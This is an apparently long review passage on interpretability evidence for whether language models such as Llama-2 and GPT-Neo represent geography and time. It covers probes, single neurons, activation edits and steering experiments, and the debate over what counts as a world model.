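Gurnee and Tegmark searched the Llama-2 models for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's weights. Such a neuron reads from or writes to the probe's direction. They then used each neuron's weights as a probe, taking the dot product with the activation for each name and comparing the results with the true locations or dates. For neuron 3,610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B (L19.3610), the correlation with the release dates of artworks was 0.77. The neurons also responded to location or date for every type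 of entity.

Gurnee and Tegmark treat a probe as an approximate upper bound on what the model represents, because it is trained on the true answers to find the best weighting of all the numbers in an activation. They treat a single neuron as a lower bound, because its weights come only from the model's training to predict the next token. They expect the model to spread each feature over many neurons, so one neuron should capture only part of it.

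The neurons are good evidence against the objection that the probe constructs the dates and locations itself, since their weights existed before the probe did. But Gurnee and Tegmark used the probe to pick them out of hundreds of thousands, and the best match among so many will look good partly by luck. A neuron can also correlate with a date or location without representing it. One that responds to tropical climates would follow latitude, and one that responds to styles of pop music would follow release dates.

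### Fixing or removing a neuron

Gurnee and Tegmark tested neuron L19.3610 on a song, a film and a book, using prompts of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". The next token is the digit for the decade. They fixed the neuron at one value for every token of the prompt, repeated this for a range of values, and recorded the probabilities of the top five next tokens. Changing this neuron alone changed the predicted decade in all three cases. They ran the same test on nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison.

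The neuron can therefore influence a date the model writes. But the test used only three prompts, and the fixed values may lie outside the range the neuron takes in ordinary text. A neuron that made "8" more likely than "6" after "19" would also give this result, even if it didn't represent time.

In another experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark set one neuron at a time to zero while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles about places and about recent art and entertainment. They measured the increase in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, an increase of 1 means this probability fell to about 37% of its previous value. For each neuron, the table describes the ten positions in the text where setting it to zero increased the loss most.

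| Neuron | Matches a probe for | Increase in loss | Tokens that became harder to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20.7573 | Space | 1.76 to 2.11 | Seven codes for tropical climates ("Aw" and "Am"), two temperatures and a month |
| L20.7423 | Space | 1.07 to 1.97 | "Europe" five times, "Western", "Southern", two digits of years and the start of a name |
| L18.9387 | Time | 1.25 to 2.25 | Nine titles, mostly of pop songs and albums from around 1990, and a name |
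| L19.3610 | Time | 0.81 to 1.08 | Seven titles, two digits of years and a name |

The codes come from the Köppen system for classifying climates. Where the effect was largest, the probability of the correct code fell to about an eighth of its original value. In the last row, most of the tokens that depend on L19.3610 are words in titles, which also makes it less likely that L19.3610 just favours certain digits.

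Gurnee and Tegmark call these neurons "very strong evidence" that the model has learned and uses features of space and time. The removals show that Llama-2 uses the neurons, but the affected words also fit simpler features. L20.7573 could respond to tropical climates and L20.7423 to membership of Europe, the kind of label that a probe could itself turn into a map. The experiment also doesn't compare these neurons with others. Any neuron has ten positions in the text where removing it increases the loss most, and in articles about places many of these will concern geography. Comparing the average increase in loss over all the text for these neurons and for randomly chosen ones would show how much the model depends on them.

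### Moving a city's coordinates

Chen and colleagues edited whole activations of GPT-Neo. They kept the probe fixed and changed the activation h in small steps so that the probe's prediction moved towards a chosen location:

h ← h − η × ∂L/∂h

L is the probe's error for that location, and the gradient ∂L/∂h measures how the error changes with a small change in each number of the activation. The number η sets the step size. Subtracting the gradient makes the location that the probe reads more accurate, and adding it makes that location less accurate.

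One study trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, and then edited an earlier layer. The classifier's accuracy rose when the edits sharpened the location information, fell when they degraded it, and did not change when they added random noise. The study also moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. This raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its final answer.

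These results are weak evidence on whether GPT-Neo uses location. Transformer layers only add to the residual stream, so an edit in the middle of the model can reach the last layer even if no layer in between uses it. The classifier could then detect the edit itself.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues examined the model's next word. The prompts gave a city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of". They edited the activation of the name's last token at layer 12 in 80 steps, then ran the remaining layers.

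| Edit | Change in accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy | Change in the correct country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location sharpened | +0.0018 | +0.0035 | +0.0118 |
| Location degraded | −0.4959 | −0.6984 | −9.25 |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct country is among the model's five most likely next tokens. The score is the number the model converts into a probability.

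Chen and colleagues found that the small improvement was statistically significant over 100 repetitions. They suggest that GPT-Neo was already close to its best performance, so better location information could hardly help, while removing it greatly worsened the model's predictions. They conclude that the model uses location to predict the next word.

The explanation fits poorly with the model's accuracy before the edits. Degrading the location brought accuracy down to nearly zero, so accuracy must have started at about 0.5, meaning GPT-Neo got about half the countries wrong. If the model worked out the country from the coordinates that the probe reads, correcting those coordinates should have fixed many of these mistakes, but it fixed about one answer in 550. Some mistakes may have had other causes, such as the model writing "the" before "United States". The later layers could also have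 used the other tokens of the name, which the edit left unchanged.

### Why damage is weak evidence

The asymmetry could come from the edits themselves. For a linear probe with squared error, each step moves the activation along the probe's weights by an amount proportional to the current error. Suppose a probe places a city 5 degrees too far north, and each step changes the error by 5%. After 80 sharpening steps, the error is 5 × 0.95⁸⁰, or about 0.08 degrees. After 80 degrading steps, it is 5 × 1.05⁸⁰, or about 248 degrees, which is more than the 180 degrees of latitude between the poles. The degrading edit moves the activation about 50 times as far as the sharpening edit. Other probes would give different numbers, but only sharpening has a target to stop at.

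An activation pushed that far may be unlike any the model produced in training, so the later layers could fail regardless of what the direction represents. One control is to push the activation equally far in a random direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this for edits to the language in which a model answers, scaling each random vector to the same length as the real edit. Chen and colleagues tried random noise only with the classifier, not in the next-word test, where the large drop occurred.

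Random directions are a weak control, however. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how sensitive four models' outputs were to small steps in different directions. The sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, so most of a random step goes in directions that hardly affect the output. They also fitted linear probes for 50 concepts and found that the probes' directions affected the output only 38% more than random ones. The same direction could promote a concept in one sentence and suppress it in another, so a failed edit on one prompt doesn't prove that the model ignores the information.

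A better control is to ask the edited model questions that don't depend on location, such as when the city was founded. If GPT-Neo has lost only the city's location, it should still answer them. If it can't, the edit has damaged the whole activation. Chen and colleagues leave the effect of their edits on non-geographic tasks to future work.

The most convincing evidence would be an intervention that makes the model give a specific wrong answer. Random damage can stop the model from writing "Japan" after Tokyo, but it is very unlikely to make it write "Argentina". Chen and colleagues came closest with the move to Buenos Aires, but they tested it only on the classifier.

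*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) raises two further objections to the experiment. First, GPT-Neo learned only to predict likely text, so a fair test would measure whether an edit makes its predictions more probable, rather than more often true. Second, the experiment tested no alternative to geography. Researchers could edit the activations to match how often words occur together, and compare the effect with that of an edit towards real coordinates. Word statistics and geography differ for pairs such as Australia and Sydney, which probably appear together more often than Australia and its capital, Canberra.

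### Swapping one attribute of a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes the missing control, a check that changing one attribute leaves the others unchanged. It covers 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude, as well as four other types of entity. The aim is to find a part of the activation that holds one attribute and replace it with the same part from another city's activation. Replacing Paris's continent with Tokyo's should change the model's answer for the continent to Asia and leave its answer for the language as French. The score averages how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the others stay the same.

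On Llama-2-7B, the best method scored 60.1% for entities outside its training data, averaged over all entity types. Features from a kind of linear probe scored 48.8%, and replacing the whole activation, which swaps every attribute at once, scored 40.5%. The probe's result suggests that a direction that predicts an attribute well often doesn't control it cleanly.

Latitude and longitude were among the hardest attributes to separate. Features that changed one also changed the other, even when Huang and colleagues trained them not to. One possible explanation is that Llama-2 stores each place as a whole rather than as two numbers. Another is that the features control numerical answers in general, since both attributes have the same range of outputs. The country became easier to isolate up to layer 16, halfway through the model, about where the accuracy of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes levels off.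 A later benchmark, *MIB* (2025), reuses the test for the cities' country, continent and language, but not for their coordinates.

### Editing a year of birth

Dates and coordinates allow a stricter test than categories because the size of an edit should match the size of the change in the answer. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, note that most editing experiments have targeted discrete features such as singular and plural. They edited how strongly verbs favour one sentence structure over another, and the model's choice of structure shifted accordingly. They also found a signal related to prediction errors in the same vectors that the model did not use when producing text, so a graded quantity can be readable without affecting the output.

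Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested this for years of birth in Llama-2-13B. They fitted a regression from the model's activations to its own answers for 1,000 well-known people, then moved the activations of 100 others along the directions it found. For Karl Popper, born in 1902, larger and larger steps along one direction produced the answers 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and 2012, while steps the other way never produced a year before 1880. Across all 100 people, the size of the edit and the year in the answer had a rank correlation of 0.84. Random damage would not put the answers in order like this, so the model does use the direction when it answers. The effect was weaker for longitude, with a correlation of 0.55. The birth-year edits also changed the model's answers for year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. This is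 partly expected, since people born later usually die later, but edits also affected unrelated quantities. In Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the property that an edit targeted and 0.53 for the others, so many of the directions may encode large and small numbers in general.

### Years and verb tense

Choosing a verb tense after "In 1960, there" also takes a date, but the model doesn't have to state a number. Besides finding the year at which models switch tense, van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a single direction in OLMo2-7B's residual stream that controls the choice. For two prompts with different years, they replaced one activation's component along the direction with the other's:

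h′ = h − (h · u)u + (s · u)u

Here h is the activation for the prompt that the model is completing, s is the activation for the other prompt, and u is the direction, with length 1. If h comes from a prompt about 1960 and s from one about 2500, the swap should make the model switch to the future tense. The researchers trained u on 20,480 pairs of prompts to make such swaps succeed, then tested it on 1,024 other pairs. The years in the prompts ranged from 1000 to 4000.

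The swaps worked at the last token of the year from layer 4 to layer 22. When van Adrichem and colleagues wrote the prompts in capitals, which they had not done in training, the swaps still gave the right tense in up to 74% of pairs. Accuracy was higher at every layer for ordinary prompts. A random direction gave 14%, which is the share of pairs in which the tense should stay the same. The method also failed completely on a copy of the model with random weights, so the effect depends on something the model has learned.

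Van Adrichem and colleagues ran a separate test that supports the location of the effect, switching off the attention or MLP output in five neighbouring layers at one token. The tense changed most when they did this in the early layers at the year, or in the later layers at the end of the prompt.

However, the direction may not encode a specific year. The output has only two outcomes, past or not, so a feature that records only whether a year is before about 2023 would also explain the result of every swap. Showing that the model uses a timeline here would require an output with more possible values, such as the number of years that have passed.

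In the early layers, the direction also responds to numbers that aren't years. Van Adrichem and colleagues took activations from sums such as "999 − 1 + 1789 is" and swapped them into prompts about years. The tense came out right in 88% to 100% of cases from layer 1 to layer 10, but in only 35% at layer 22. They conclude that the direction becomes specific to time in the later layers. The test covers only the past tense, because all nine numbers they took from the sums lie between 1066 and 2001.

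The algorithm chose the direction for its effect on tense, and the researchers did not compare it with the direction of a probe trained to predict years. The prompts also give the year in digits, not through a name.

For named events, van Adrichem and colleagues found no sign that the models use the date to choose the tense. They gave 29 prompts about events from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", to base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2. The past tense was always the most likely continuation, even for events after the end of the training data. The models may not have known when the later events would take place, and sentences that open this way usually describe the past. But the probability of the present or future tense did not rise for recent events.

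## Do the results show a world model of space and time?

Gurnee and Tegmark softened their claim between the first version of their paper, from October 2023, and the published one. In the first abstract, they described a debate over whether language models learn only superficial statistics or a coherent model of the process that generates their data, and sided with the view that they learn "literal world models". In the published abstract, they claim only that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They add that maps and timelines are not in themselves a dynamic causal world model. In the discussion, they "conjecture, but do not show" that the model builds on these maps and timelines in a larger causal model, which it uses for inference and prediction. In the caption under their maps, however, they call the maps "spatial and temporal world models".

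### The objection from Marcus and Davis

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, had little doubt about the results in the first version, but objected that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". Sentences about Dallas and Austin tend to mention Texas, so a regression can find their rough location even if the model has no map. Marcus also pointed out that the probe puts some North American cities in the Atlantic, a mistake he thought no person would make.

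The misplaced cities are weak evidence on their own, because the ridge penalty pulls predictions towards the average, which could put an American city in the ocean even if the model represents its location well.

Ernie Davis, who wrote a book on AI with Marcus, proposed testing this by asking the model for the distance between a misplaced city and a correctly placed one. Suppose the probe puts Pittsburgh 30 degrees too far east. Pittsburgh is about 5,900 km from Lisbon, but the probe's position for it is only about 3,500 km away. If the model calculates distances from the positions that the probe reads, its answer should be too short by a similar amount, but Davis bet that it would not be.

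A correct answer would not settle the question, because the model could have memorised the distance or could represent the towns' positions more accurately than the probe recovers them. A more informative test would use many pairs of little-known towns, whose distances rarely appear in text, and check whether the model's errors match the probe's. Nobody appears to have published this test for Llama-2.

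Davis also complained that the map puts longitude on a straight scale, but that scale comes from the probe's training data, so it isn't evidence about how the model represents longitude.

Gurnee and Tegmark's published wording is consistent with part of Marcus's objection, whether or not they changed it in reply. Both sides now agree that the probes do not demonstrate a causal model, but they still disagree about how much it matters that probes can read a map from a language model. Gurnee and Tegmark consider a model of space and time a necessary ingredient of a larger world model, while Marcus thinks that models which cannot be used for other purposes hardly deserve the name.

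### Four meanings of "world model"

Marcus agreed with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that the dispute depends on what "model" means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that researchers can test. (This Li is Kenneth Li, who is unrelated to the earlier study of years.) A network contains a world model if, at least approximately,

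g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here w is the state of the world, α is the process that turns it into the network's input, and f is the network's layers up to the activation. The function g is a simple one, such as a linear probe, and φ is a simple description of the world. For the places Gurnee and Tegmark study, α is people writing about the Earth, and φ gives a place's latitude and longitude.

This condition is easy to meet, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add others. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result. It is "emergent" only if no equally simple function of the output gives the same result, which excludes networks that learn to output the quantity directly. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output.

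They write that more work is needed to call Gurnee and Tegmark's finding a learned world model, because word co-occurrence already contains a rough linear model of geography. By their standard, whether the map is learned depends on what counts as the input. Llama-2 receives only a name, and probes on the unprocessed name or its spelling do far worse than probes on later layers. By that comparison, the map is learned. If the input also includes the co-occurrence statistics of the training text, the case is weaker, because entity vectors based on those statistics recover much of the same map.

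Their definition concerns the inside of a network, not its behaviour. For example, they think it unhelpful to say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicts every position from a lookup table, even though it never makes a mistake. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests behaviour instead. It defines a world model as a set of states and a mapping from inputs to states, and examines how a model adapts to new tasks whose answers depend only on the state. For places, one could teach a model the values of an invented quantity that depends only on latitude for some cities, then check whether its guesses for other cities also follow latitude.

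Other definitions also require a world model to predict the consequences of actions. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by acting, a world model usually represents both the state of the environment and how actions change it. Quanta Magazine describes a world model as a simplified representation that an AI system can use to evaluate decisions before carrying them out. Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, gives the example of a video game, which tracks entities and their locations, properties and motions.

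These definitions suggest four meanings, each more demanding than the one before:

| Meaning | Test that would count | Results for dates and places |
|---|---|---|
| Readable map: a simple function recovers dates or positions from activations | Probes on new names, compared with the same probes on static embeddings | Probes are accurate, but entity vectors match some of the models |
| Map in use: the model's output depends on the date or position | Edits that change the answer to a specific, predicted one | Edits shift years of birth in order; the evidence for places is weaker |
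| Map for inference: the model combines positions to answer new questions | Davis's distances, or new tasks that depend on position | Tests on invented maps and short prompts, but apparently not on Llama-2's map |
| Simulation: the model predicts how actions change the state | Tracking a position through a series of moves | Tests on abstract grids only |

### Is a readable map enough?

Barenholtz thinks decoding alone cannot distinguish a representation of the world from word associations. Barenholtz therefore wants researchers to report every probe result next to the score of static embeddings on the same items, and then to ask whether the language model scores higher only because it does the same kind of sorting more finely or because it has a different kind of structure.

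Barenholtz made the same comparison for the claim that language models represent pain. Averaged word vectors distinguished sentences about pain from matched controls with a score of 0.85 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 25 language models in the original study scored 0.91 to 1.00. A probe can therefore detect "pain" from fixed word vectors, so a probe's success is poor evidence of anything beyond word use.

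Barenholtz adds that a map should order places within a country, and that the language models' advantage is smallest within countries. Their gain in R² is smallest there, but R² hardly reflects order within countries. The within-country correlation for latitude is 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and only 0.06 for GloVe, so Llama-2-7B's result is poor but much better than that of averaged word vectors.

### The Othello comparison

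The best-known evidence that predicting the next token can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello. Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues trained a transformer on random legal games, written as lists of moves, without showing it a board. A small nonlinear probe could still read the contents of each square from the transformer's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

The researchers then edited the activations until the probe decoded a different board. The transformer predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even for boards that no legal game can reach. Random damage to the activations would not produce this result, because a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so legality depends on many squares. The impossible boards also rule out that the model had memorised what to play in each position.

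In that experiment, linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4%. Later work showed that linear probes can read the Othello board if they look for the current player's discs and the opponent's discs instead of black and white ones. A straight scale may likewise be the wrong target for longitude.

Edits to a model's representations of dates and places have not produced a result as clean as the one for Othello. The closest is the experiment by Heinzerling and Inui, in which larger edits produced later years of birth. One reason is that the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves are legal, so researchers know what the model should do after an edit. By contrast, few of the words that might follow "Tashkent" depend on where Tashkent is. The Othello transformer had also learned nothing but Othello, while Llama-2 uses the same activations for every topic.

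Even in the Othello network, the world model explains only part of the behaviour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that closer study of the network also found many brittle rules of thumb. They suspect that in a general-purpose model one can hope to find at most a "local" world model, which works only for some kinds of input. The experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues fit this view, since a prompt that changed the current year changed the year the model stated but rarely its verb tense.

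### Combining positions to answer new questions

You can use a map to work out facts that nobody has written down, such as the distance between two villages. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* tested whether a language model could do this for an invented city of 100 by 100 km with 1,024 places. It trained a small Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, on sentences that gave the distance and direction between pairs of places. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model's distances for the remaining pairs were off by 0.11% on average. After training on 40%, they were off by 2.6%.

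The model then learned to describe shortest routes from examples that left out 200 places. Asked for a route between two of these places, it never found the exact shortest one, but its routes started about 5 km from the correct start and ended about 10 km from the correct destination. A copy that had not first learned the distances missed both points by about 50 km, roughly what random guessing would give. What the model had learned from distances therefore helped it with a different task.

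However, the training sentences stated the geometry directly, which ordinary text rarely does. Transfer between tasks is also not guaranteed, as Park found with Atlantis.

Positions can also come from the prompt instead of the training data. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, fitted linear probes to a Llama-3.2 model's activations on sentences such as "The cup is above the table". The probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. The researchers then tested whether the vector for "above" plus the vector for "right" gives the vector for "diagonally above and right". In the full activations, the sum and the actual vector were about 67 degrees apart. When the activations were reduced to a few principal components, the angle fell to about 6 degrees. So the directions add up in a small part of the activations, which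 also contain much that does not fit this pattern.

They also added the vector for a relation to the activation at the end of the prompt and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added relation in 74.3% of 600 cases:

| Relation | Above | Below | Left | Right | In front | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 62% | 5% |

Tehenan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses the spatial representation. But adding a vector for "left" just before the answer could simply make the word "left" more likely. A stronger test would change the cup's position in the model's representation and then ask about a book whose position the prompt gives only relative to the cup. If the model uses the representation, its answer about the book should change too.

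Chu and colleagues separate recall from inference by testing how well their three models describe Airbnb locations, both in places seen in training and in parts of each city withheld from training. One version of the model received the coordinates as text, and another received them as a continuous code of 144 numbers, in which nearby places have similar values. The table shows how similar in meaning the generated descriptions for Los Angeles were to the real ones, with 1 being a perfect match.

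| Model | Seen places, text | Seen places, code | Left-out areas, text | Left-out areas, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.533 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.535 | 0.543 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.557 | 0.552 | 0.542 | 0.545 |

Text coordinates were better for recalling places in the training data, and the continuous code was better for areas left out of it. The differences are small, and in London gpt-oss-20b did better with the code on training places too. Reusing the descriptions of the four nearest training places scored 0.521 in the left-out areas. Every version in the table beat this, so they did more than copy nearby descriptions.

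The experiment shows that a model can fill gaps in a map after suitable training. It provides less evidence about the geography that models learn from ordinary text, because before the extra training, the models' descriptions of Los Angeles were no better than descriptions picked at random from the training data.

### Predicting the effects of actions

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, come closest to testing whether language models simulate changes in space. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B three kinds of puzzle. In the first, the model has to combine relations, such as A being left of B and B above C. In the second, it has to rotate a scene or change the point of view. In the third, it has to work out the final position from a starting position and a series of movements. The models had to answer with a single token, without writing out any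 reasoning. An and colleagues also fitted linear probes for the relevant position or direction. The table gives the English results for the instruction-tuned models, with the probe's R² at the best layer.

| Puzzle | Qwen accuracy | Qwen R² | Llama accuracy | Llama R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining relations | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Rotation and viewpoint | 28% | about 0 | 2% | about 0 |
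| Following movements | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

Probes predicted the final position after a series of movements with an R² of about 0.4, so the models keep some track of a changing state. This is far below the 0.88 for the locations of real places, which the models only have to recall. In the instruction-tuned models, the information peaked in the middle layers and faded towards the last ones. An and colleagues conclude that the representations are short-lived, differ from one kind of puzzle to another and contribute little to the final answer.

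The probes read positions from Llama as well as from Qwen, yet Llama answered almost every question wrongly. Its accuracy is well below chance, so it probably failed to follow the answer format, and its low scores are weak evidence about its spatial ability. The restriction to one token also matters, because newer and larger models can work through such puzzles in writing, and a model could track a position in its text instead of in its activations.

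Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets cannot test whether a model simulates a changing world, because the facts in them, such as a city's location or a person's year of death, are fixed. In Othello, every move changes the board, so a probe that reads the board correctly after each move is evidence that the network updates its representation of the board. A probe that reads Tashkent's location shows at most that the model has stored it.
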